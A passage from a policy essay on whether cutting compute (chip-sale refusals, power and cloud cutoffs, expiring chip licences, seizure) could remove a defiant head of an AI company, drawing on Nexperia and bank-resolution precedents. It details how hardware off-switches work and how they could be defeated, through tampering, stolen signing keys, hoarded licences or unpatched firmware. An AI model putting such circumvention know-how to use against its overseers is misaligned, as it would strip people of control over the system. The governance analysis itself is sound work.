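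A freeze on chip sales might not stop a controller, but it would make her fall behind her rivals. Better algorithms would let her train more capable models on the chips she already has, so she might still build something dangerous. Her rivals would have better algorithms too, along with more chips.

She would probably also find fewer improvements of her own, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. If her research compute stayed the same while a rival's grew 2.5 times a year, and both had the same amount of labour, the rival would progress about 1.5 times as fast as her after one year and 2.3 times as fast after two. The real gap might be larger, since AI systems now do some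 of the research labour and also need compute.

Some improvements also work much better in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A controller who couldn't do larger runs would benefit less from these improvements. Davidson was writing about a different question, whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware, and thinks scale dependence has only a small effect on that.

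Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also calls it an important foundation, but predicts that progress may speed up even if training runs don't get much bigger. Both points seem right. Efficient algorithms make a refusal to sell less effective at keeping a controller below a fixed level of capability, but they do much less to help her keep up with the leaders.

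### How long a refusal would take to matter

A refusal to sell would do almost nothing in the first weeks of a boardroom dispute. A fast-growing developer might begin to suffer within three to six months, when machines it had promised to customers failed to arrive. It could lose its place among the leading developers within a year or two. Investors and engineers would expect this, so the pressure on the controller might start well before the shortage.

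Nvidia could not freeze Anthropic's computing capacity by itself, because Anthropic's models also run on other companies' chips. All of Anthropic's suppliers would have to withhold new capacity. Google's capacity would be even harder to freeze, because only its manufacturing partners could stop the supply of its own chips.

A refusal to sell does have the advantage, for a board, of damaging nothing. The successor would inherit working data centres, and deliveries could resume the next day. As with the electricity account, an appointee with a court judgment could tell Nvidia to hold the company's orders until the old management had left.

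A refusal to sell chips would least affect a controller who already has a model she is happy with and enough chips to run it. Unless the maker had built in a way to disable those chips after the sale, her suppliers would have to wait for them to wear out.

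## Can switches built into chips do it?

A chip maker could design its chips to stop working unless somebody outside the data centre keeps approving them. A controller who owned the building, the generators and the chips would still depend on that outsider. Researchers call this kind of function a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning one built into a chip or its firmware (the basic software that starts and runs the chip) that checks, reports or limits what the owner does with the chip.

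Offline licensing is the hardware-enabled mechanism that comes closest to a usable off-switch. The chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence. This licence is a small file that the owner can copy onto the chip, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

### How a licence keeps a chip running

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. A regulator signs licences with a private digital key that it keeps secret. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can be used to check that a signature is genuine but not to forge one.

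Each licence contains the ID of the one chip it is for, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. Nvidia's H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so that licence would last a little over six days. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. It starts up and checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
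2. It looks for a licence with the regulator's signature, its own ID, and a serial number higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the serial number permanently, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It works normally while the allowance counts down.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it shows an error message and does no more work until it gets one.

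Other designs slow the chip down without stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 such mechanisms, mentions a RAND proposal in which a chip without a licence runs at 1% of its normal performance.

The regulator stops a chip by withholding its next licence rather than by sending a command, so the chip keeps working until it has used up the licences it already has. An owner who expected this could save licences in advance. Petrie proposes making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

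Shorter licences would let the regulator stop a chip sooner, but the chip's memory may limit how short they can be. Petrie suggests recording used licences in memory in which each bit can change only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence took one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life could get a new licence about every 18 days, which would be fast enough for most boardroom disputes. Alternatively, the chip could request new permission every time it starts, but this makes the system more complicated.

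### What the chip needs, and which chips have it

Petrie's design needs three security features. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, or the owner could write a version without the licence check. It must also reject old firmware, or the owner could go back to a version from before licensing. And it needs memory that the owner can't easily rewrite, to hold the chip's ID and the record of used licences.

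Nvidia's published description suggests that the H100 has all three, though Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory was free. Nvidia's newer chips probably have at least the same features. On this basis, Petrie estimated that a developer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that within a year licensing could cover both new chips and those already sold.

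More than two and a half years later, no maker is known to have put offline licensing on an AI chip. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a licensing system that already works commercially. Intel's product is decent evidence that a chip can enforce a licence against ordinary customers, who have little to gain from breaking the lock. A defiant controller would have more reason to break it, because she could lose her position if it held.

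Ansari is more cautious than Petrie and rates off-switches built into the hardware as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. The two assessments are compatible, because Petrie's 2024 design is a quick firmware measure that a determined owner might defeat, while Ansari was rating something stronger. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build.

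### Other mechanisms that sound similar

News reports often call several different hardware-enabled mechanisms "kill switches", but most of them couldn't stop anything. The last column gives Ansari's ratings.

| Mechanism | What happens | Could it stop a defiant controller? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The chip sends a signed report about itself, such as its firmware version | No | Commercial versions exist, but need research to withstand a determined attacker |
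| Location check | A server times the chip's reply to estimate how far away it is | No, unless the chip locks when it fails the check | Near-term, in software |
| Remote disabling | An outsider turns off a chip or slows it down | Yes, if the owner can't block the order | Needs research |
| Offline licensing built into the hardware | The chip halts when its licence runs out | Yes, after a delay | Needs research |

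Location checks that run in software need more engineering but no basic research. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a query, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). The method would help to find smuggled chips, but it would help less a board that has dismissed its chief executive, because the board already knows where the company's data centres are.

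Attestation would be more useful to a board because it could show, before any dispute, whether the company had installed the licensing firmware on all its chips.

### Nvidia and the H20

In July 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20, a slower chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

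Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied a few days later in a blog post that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. In his view, a switch beyond the owner's control is a permanent flaw that hackers will eventually find. He contrasted such a switch with a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner chooses to turn on.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since few Chinese companies would buy a chip that Washington could turn off. But the security argument is still serious. Reber, like O'Gara and colleagues, brings up the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to let officials listen to encrypted phone calls. It had technical weaknesses and angry critics, and was never widely adopted. Offline licensing is less intrusive, because the licence check itself reveals nothing about the owner's work, but it would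 still leave many companies dependent on one system.

Nvidia has been more flexible about location checks, at least in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told *MIT Technology Review* that its representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had publicly called the same requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster added that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports. His account does not cover whether Nvidia could build a secure off-switch.

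### The Chip Security Act

Foster was talking about the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. It would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are and report any that seem to be somewhere they shouldn't be. A July 2025 draft, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks by server.

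The bill is close to becoming law. In July 2026, senators planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office (2026), in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to attach three chip-export bills (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act is probably still among them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it has not yet voted on this one.

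The Act would not give anyone the power to turn off a chip. Its text says that nobody may read it as requiring features that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. That overstates the wording it quotes, which leaves a chipmaker free to build a kill switch voluntarily.

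The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study whether further mechanisms are needed, including ones that slow chips down or shut them off, according to a critical analysis by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Location checks would also put in place some of what licensing needs, such as chips that can prove their identity and officials who keep records of them.

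### Whoever can refuse a licence can stop the chips

If one regulator holds the only signing key, it can stop every licensed chip by not signing renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes roughly this, with a central authority that approves or denies renewals, acting as a "pause button" for AI development. Petrie suggests that several regulators could each hold a key, and perhaps two thirds of them would have to sign. This is mainly for security, since a thief would have to steal several keys to forge a licence.

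The number of signatures required also determines how many key holders it takes to stop the chips. If three of five holders must sign each renewal, any three can stop the chips by refusing, because only two are left to sign. If four must sign, any two can stop them. In general, if *k* of *n* holders must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips.

It would be natural to think that requiring more signatures makes a shutdown harder. With licences it makes a shutdown easier, because the signatures are for keeping the chips on. The opposite is true of a design in which chips run until told to stop and the holders have to sign the stop order:

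| Signatures required, out of five | Holders who can stop the chips by refusing to renew | Holders needed to sign a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If the chips need a four-signature licence to keep running, two holders who side with the board can stop a defiant controller by refusing to sign. If the chips run until they receive a four-signature stop order, two holders who side with her can keep them running by refusing to sign it.

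A more basic weakness of the stop order is that a chip's owner could block it, for instance by disconnecting the chip from the internet, since she decides what information reaches the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because blocking messages to the chip wouldn't stop the licence from expiring.

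The drawback of that reliability is that the chips would stop even if a key holder failed to sign because of a cyberattack, a lost key or an unrelated quarrel. Ansari lists what to do about an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of such schemes. Unless the law required key holders to give reasons, it might be hard to tell a considered refusal from an administrative failure.

### Giving the keys to several states

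Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, and everything going in or out of the chip would pass through this processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the chip would erase its secret keys and could also disable itself permanently. The guarantee processor could enforce rules and confirm facts about the owner's work, such as how much compute went into a model, without revealing the details.

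The proposal is meant for governments that don't trust each other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how states might share control of the rules. In their basic version, a handful of major states or blocs must all sign each update, so any of them can veto a new rule. Each update expires after perhaps three months.

Without a fallback, a veto would also shut down all the chips, and one state could make almost any demand as the deadline approached. So Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of states extend the existing rules. Choosing that number is difficult. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three blocs must sign, two could threaten to refuse unless the third met their demands.

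These rules would apply to everyone, so they are no help in removing one controller. For that, the states would need the proposal's operating licences, which can apply to particular chips and work much like Petrie's earlier design. The licence might come from the government of the country where the chips are, from any one of several governments, or from a majority of them. Letting any one government issue a licence would protect companies from political abuse, because a chip would stop only if every government refused. But it would also let a defiant controller stay in power with the help of a single friendly government, so an American board might need Beijing's cooperation to remove an American chief executive.

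Petrie and colleagues also consider letting every chip do some things without a licence, such as working in a small cluster or running a model that officials have approved as safe. They compare this to a bill of rights. These exemptions would be a sensible protection for ordinary users, but a controller whose current model had been approved could keep running it without a licence.

Aarne and Petrie describe another danger, which might make states refuse to join at all. One state could find a flaw that freed its own chips from the rules, then withhold its signature to prevent everyone else from changing the rules. It would then be the only state able to develop AI without limits.

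Nobody has built this system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect strong physical security to take several years. Ansari rates as speculative a related idea, in which several parties must sign before a training run can start.

### How the switch could fail

**Older chips.** Chips built without a licence requirement would keep working without a licence. A firmware update could add the requirement to some chips already sold, but the owner would have to install it, and a controller who had already been dismissed would have no reason to. Governments could make installation a condition of buying more chips, as Petrie suggests, but this would give them little influence over an owner who already has enough. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such mechanisms keeps growing while people discuss adding them.

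**Tampering.** Licensing has to protect the chip from its own owner, who can keep it for months and examine it with any equipment, whereas most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Commercial firms would mostly look for mistakes in the software, and good design can prevent much of this kind of attack. The other two groups could also attack the hardware, but doing so chip by chip becomes impractical with thousands of chips.

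Ansari thinks the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, since perfect protection isn't possible. That makes sense against a state that wants to keep a treaty's benefits and fears being caught. It works less well against a defiant controller, who is already breaking the rules in public. She also wouldn't need to free every chip, because a small fraction could run her existing model. And she would have an advanced AI model to help her look for software flaws.

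But her engineers might refuse to defeat the licence check. If a court had ordered them to stop, defeating the check would be clear evidence of contempt. They might also break some very expensive chips while trying.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a tougher design for future chips. Thousands of small security blocks would be scattered across the chip, each checking for authorisation and controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that blocks with proper protection against tampering would need more.

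**Stolen keys.** Anyone with the regulator's private key could sign licences for any chip. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to make firmware without the licence check look genuine. In 2022 hackers stole certificates that Nvidia used to sign software, and criminals then used them to disguise malware as Nvidia's.

A controller might not have to steal anything. Google presumably controls firmware signing for the AI chips it designs. If Google's leadership turned defiant, its engineers could issue an update that removed the check. For the check to bind Google, the company would have to build somebody else's public key permanently into the chip, as in Petrie's 2025 design, and an outsider would have to verify that it had done so.

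A faulty licence system could halt work at hospitals, banks and laboratories that have nothing to do with the dispute. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. A similar error in licensing firmware could stop most of the world's AI chips, and an attack on the office that issues licences could do the same more slowly. Chips could hold a few spare licences as a precaution, but anyone refusing to give up control of an AI would have them too.

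Mistakes can also unlock chips. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then a few weeks later accidentally published software that removed the limit. Petrie points out that a single flawed but properly signed firmware release could let some owners escape licensing indefinitely, since they could refuse to install the correction.

### Could it work by the end of 2031?

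Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that secure metering on AI chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

A board would need switches in most of the chips its own company uses, not in every chip in the world. If all new chips had a switch from the end of 2028, and the total stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, older chips would provide only about 6% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2031. But that 6% would be about six times all the AI compute that exists today. A controller who had kept her older chips could still run a large business on them, even if she fell far behind her rivals.

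The firmware version could be ready much sooner, perhaps within a year of a decision to build it. It would be easier to defeat, but it might be good enough for a company in a known building whose staff don't want to go to jail. For it to work against a defiant controller, several things would have to be true:

- A government has required licensing, or the largest buyers have demanded it. No bill close to passing in Congress is known to do so.
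- The company installed it, and proved that it had, before the dispute began.
- The controller can't sign firmware for her own chips.
- Licences last weeks, not months, and she has not been able to save them up.
- Enough key holders will refuse to renew once a court has ruled against her.

The chance of all this being in place by the end of 2031 is probably below one in ten. Politics is a bigger obstacle than technology, because Nvidia opposes kill switches, foreign buyers fear them, and the Chip Security Act disclaims them. A serious AI accident could quickly change the politics. Petrie and colleagues mention such an accident and fear of international instability as possible reasons for governments to start coordinating.

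The switch would matter most for developers that run Nvidia's chips in their own data centres, such as Meta and SpaceX's xAI. If a developer rents chips, the cloud company can already close its account. Refusing a licence for a rented chip would also stop the cloud company from giving that chip to another customer, because the licence applies to the chip rather than its user.

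## Does shutting down the computers remove the controller?

If the holders of the signing keys let a company's licences lapse, its chips stop working, but this does not remove a chief executive who has stayed in her office after the board dismissed her. The other ways of taking away her compute have much the same limitation. The table compares six ways of cutting off compute against the four outcomes a cutoff might achieve.

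| Lever | Stops the system? | Pressure | Ouster | Succession | Speed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to suspend access | For users only | Strong, if she can obey and keep her job | No | No | Hours | Yes, almost at once |
| Power cut | At that site, once backup power runs out | Strong | No | No | Days, plus any court fight | Yes, if somebody has the keys to restart |
| Cloud cutoff | Only if every provider acts | Strong | Possibly | Possibly, if the provider gives the account to the successor | Minutes, but perhaps months of notice first | Yes |
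| Refused deliveries | No | Weak at first, then growing | No | No | Months to years | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Expired chip licences | On chips that need a licence | Strong | No | No | Days to weeks, but no AI chip is known to need one yet | Yes, with a new licence |
| Seizure | At that site | Strong | Possibly | Possibly, if the weights are readable and staff help | Days to months | Slowly, and the owner may sue |

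These are rough judgements. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a leading AI developer, gives similar speeds for two of the levers: changes to chip orders take months or years, and moving existing machines to another developer takes weeks, if that developer can get them running.

A "no" under ouster means only that the lever doesn't force the controller out by itself; she might still resign under pressure. Only a cloud cutoff and a seizure could lead directly to succession, because in both cases somebody can reach the company's accounts and files. The other four levers withhold something from the controller but give nothing to her successor.

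### What a successor needs besides computers

The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To use a copy, the successor also needs the decryption key and the software that runs the model.

**Credentials.** These include the cloud accounts, the company's bank accounts and the administrator passwords, which San Francisco lacked in 2008.

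In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned as chief executive within five days. jhallard argues that much of a leading developer's knowledge is in the heads of people who can leave whenever they like. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, a government forces a developer to obey it, three or four key people leave within a month, and the reorganisations that follow slow down the remaining staff. As a result, the government controls a company that is no longer among the leaders.

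This may change as AI takes over more of the research. jhallard thinks a developer that depends on 15 executives would be much easier to take over than one that depends on 200 researchers. That would help a successor, but also a defiant controller, who could keep her model running with a few loyal people.

The successor needs the recognised right to act for the company, and the company needs sound legal title to the model, which it may not have. The law firm Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, on AI company bankruptcies, calls training data and model weights "legally radioactive".

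A cutoff may leave the controller with the model weights, her passwords, her staff and the ability to sign for the company. If a utility disconnects her data centre, the weights are still on the disks, and probably backed up elsewhere. Her passwords still work on everything outside the building, and her engineers are still on the payroll. If the board has voted to remove her, she has lost her title, but banks and suppliers may go on accepting her signature until a court or a company registry tells them otherwise. Allen Wu ran Arm China this way for almost two years after its board voted to remove him.

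The cutoff may even hurt the board's chosen successor more than the controller. Engineers with no machines to work on will get offers from rivals, and customers will switch to another developer, so the company may be much smaller by the time the successor takes over.

### How a Dutch court replaced the head of Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government and a Dutch court both acted against Zhang Xuezheng, the head of Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Zhang also controlled Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, so Wingtech was not going to dismiss him.

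Some of the pressure came from the US government. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions on Wingtech to the companies Wingtech owned.

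The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no government had used since 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister was concerned that Zhang had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign company. The order let the ministry block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, but it did not remove Zhang.

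Zhang's own colleagues had him suspended through a court. On 1 October several board members went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies, and alleged that Zhang had favoured Chinese firms linked to him. The chamber suspended him the same day, according to the law firm CMS. It also appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The court's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, stresses that this was not expropriation. Wingtech still owned Nexperia through a subsidiary, but it had lost its majority of the votes.

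Replacing Zhang at headquarters was easy, because his successors already worked there. Nexperia announced that its finance chief, Stefan Tilger, had become interim chief executive and that the chief operating officer was staying in his post. They knew the staff and the systems, and the court gave them the title, so nobody had to turn off a machine.

Within days, however, Beijing barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers around the world rushed to find substitutes, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*.

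On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, 50 days after issuing it, and called China's steps to restore supply "a show of goodwill". Some news reports then said that Wingtech had regained control of Nexperia. Calatayud and Kirby (2025) had to correct *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* because the court's measures were still in force. Those measures probably outlasted the minister's order because he had to worry about carmakers and a trade dispute, which the judges could ignore.

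In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept Zhang suspended and ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run. It also acknowledged that, since its October ruling, the company's Chinese divisions had split from the European and Southeast Asian ones. Headquarters tried to regain control of the Chinese divisions by withholding wafers and closing staff accounts, but failed. In September the head of the Chinese unit told Yicai that the unit had largely rebuilt its supply chain.

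The two sides then fought mostly in their home courts. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. In August the court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, along with Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech has also threatened to bring an investment treaty claim against the Dutch state (Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026)). Nexperia has sued Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

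On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found that Wingtech's conduct was an "abuse of law". It ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and set fines of up to €300 million for disobeying its orders. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court's appointees are now looking for outside investors. Wingtech says the appointees proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest. The appointees deny wanting to divide Nexperia.

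In practice Nexperia is already divided. It says its Chinese subsidiaries haven't given a substantive answer to its requests for financial data (Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026)). It has removed five of them from its accounts and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that revenue for 2025 held steady at $2.04 billion, but the split affected only the last three months of that year. Wingtech has suffered too, with revenue down 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

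Takeovers like this are rare. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) mentions Germany's control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, and German and Polish takeovers of gas companies linked to Gazprom. In those cases the most important refineries and gas stores were in the country that took control, whereas Nexperia's Dongguan plant is in China, outside the Dutch court's reach.

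An AI company could split in the same way, but while Nexperia's two halves had to divide the factories between them, each half of an AI company could keep a full copy of the model. The dismissed controller's copy would work as well as her successor's.

### How regulators take over a failing bank

Bank regulators quickly replace the people in charge of a large, complicated company without stopping it. On Friday 10 March 2023 California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. By Monday the FDIC had moved all the deposits into a new "bridge bank" with a new chief executive. Online banking, cards and cheques were working, according to JD Supra's *FDIC Creates Silicon Valley Bridge Bank* (2023).

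The next day the FDIC reminded the bank's suppliers that they were legally obliged to keep performing their contracts (FDIC's *Financial Institutions are Required to Meet Contractual Obligations with Bridge Banks* (2023)). This is close to the opposite of a compute cutoff, because the authority changed the management and told the suppliers to carry on.

The international standard is the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), from the Financial Stability Board, a body that coordinates financial regulators. It says that a regulator dealing with a failing bank should be able to:

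- replace the directors and senior managers, and override the shareholders
- move the business to a bridge company without anyone's consent
- stop counterparties from ending contracts just because of the takeover
- keep the takeover in place if somebody sues, with compensation as the remedy

None of this would work over a weekend without preparation. Under the standard, big banks keep plans for their own failure and update them at least once a year. They must show that they can produce essential information quickly, for example within 24 hours. Their service contracts must survive a takeover and be transferable to the bridge company. Regulators in the countries where a global bank operates agree beforehand how they will cooperate. The Dutch and Chinese authorities had no such agreement for Nexperia.

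In June 2026 the FDIC proposed dropping more than half of what large banks must file in their resolution plans, mainly the hypothetical failure scenarios and strategies. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) lists what the agency would still require, including a map of the bank's computer systems, its dependence on affiliated companies, and any key staff who also work for an affiliate. An AI company's board worried about a defiant chief executive should probably want much the same information.

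Bank takeovers also have drawbacks. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank kept losing deposits after the FDIC took them over, and a speech on Compliance Alliance's website calls a bridge bank "generally a costly, undesirable outcome". An AI company would lose engineers instead of deposits, and engineers might be harder to replace.

Another difference is that regulators use these powers when a bank is failing, whereas a defiant controller may be running a very profitable company. American regulators have a separate power to remove an executive who has broken the law or run a bank unsafely, even if the bank is healthy. No regulator is known to have a comparable power over AI developers.

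Almost nothing like bank resolution exists for AI developers. New Consensus, a think tank, has proposed a version in *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*. A new federal agency could take over a failing AI company, remove its managers, run it as a bridge entity and forbid anyone to delete the weights. Developers would have to keep technical documentation up to date and deposit their code with a third party. But the proposal is not law, and it is meant for companies that run out of money. Developers' own safety policies don't fill the gap. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how institutions would coordinate a response if prevention failed.

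A board could do some of this without a new law. It could keep the keys and a copy of the weights outside the chief executive's reach, and have engineers test once or twice a year that the model starts from them. It could also ask cloud providers to agree in advance whose instructions they will follow after a dismissal. A chief executive might resist these steps but would find it hard to justify her objections.

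### When is a threat to cut compute believable?

Without such preparations, the board may have to rely on pressure. A leverage holder threatens to cut the controller's compute unless she leaves, and she has to decide whether to believe the threat.

It is worth carrying out the threat only if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

*chance she leaves × value of her removal > length of the cutoff × (lost revenue + public disruption)*

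This example counts disruption only to the extent that it affects the leverage holder, through lawsuits, angry customers or angry voters. Suppose removing the controller is worth $10 billion to the leverage holder. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the table gives amounts in billions of dollars.

| Cutoff | Chance she leaves | Expected gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, four weeks | 60% | 6.0 | 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4.0 | +2.0 |
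| The same, after customers have come to depend on the system | 60% | 6.0 | 4 × (0.5 + 2.0) = 10.0 | −4.0 |
| Training only, four weeks | 25% | 2.5 | 4 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 1.6 | +0.9 |
| Everything, two days | 10% | 1.0 | 2/7 × (0.5 + 2.0) = 0.7 | +0.3 |

In the first row, the threat is believable. In the second row, hospitals, banks and government offices have built the model into their work, so the disruption does four times as much harm. The leverage holder would now lose by carrying out the threat, and the controller can work that out. She will probably stay, which lowers the 60% and further weakens the threat.

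Dependence might also make removal more valuable, since a bad controller can do more damage with a system that everyone uses. With the costs in the second row, the threat would become believable again if removal were worth more than about $16.7 billion. So dependence weakens the threat only when the cost of disruption grows faster than the value of removal.

The disruption appears to be growing. In January 2026 Britain's financial regulator opened a review that raised the issue of the industry's dependence on a few AI infrastructure providers, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). *AI concentration*, by the consultancy Control Risks, points out that customers can't easily switch AI providers because they would have to rework applications and controls. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht compares OpenAI's ambitions with the position of the East India Company, which Britain rescued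 in the 1770s because it was too important to let fail. Parliament used that rescue to gain more say over how the company governed Bengal, but an indispensable AI developer that didn't need a bailout would be in a much stronger position.

The last two rows show how a smaller cutoff can make the threat credible again. Stopping only the training doesn't affect customers, and a two-day outage ends before most of the damage is done. Each is less likely to make her leave, but both do little enough damage that she should expect the leverage holder to go ahead. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat too large to be believed can work if it is broken into a series of small ones. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was also partial and reversible, and it ended through what Lawfare calls "informal negotiations", though nobody was asking Anthropic's leaders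 to resign.

A small cutoff that interrupts training may matter little to a controller who is content with her present model. A two-day outage also warns her to copy the weights and sign up more suppliers. But it also gives her customers a reason to arrange a fallback, which would make the next cutoff less disruptive and the threat of it therefore more believable.

The main difficulty is that many leverage holders would gain very little from removing the controller. SpaceX, which gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic, has no obvious reason to care who runs Anthropic as long as it pays its rent. A court order changes these incentives because ignoring it is also expensive. In the second row, a provider would turn the machines off if it faced more than $4 billion in penalties for keeping them on.

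Even a successful threat to shut down the computers may not end the controller's power over the AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that a developer facing a stop can restructure or move its work abroad, and that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out. A controller who agrees to leave can hand over her passwords and office but keep a copy of the model, and her successor will have no way to check.

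## Are those who can cut the compute the real holders of removal power?

A board that needs Amazon or a government to dislodge its chief executive has to persuade them first. If they refuse, she may well stay. This suggests that the real power to remove her belongs to them:

1. A dismissal that nobody can enforce does not bind a defiant controller.
2. If she has the passwords and the loyalty of the staff, only leverage holders can enforce it.
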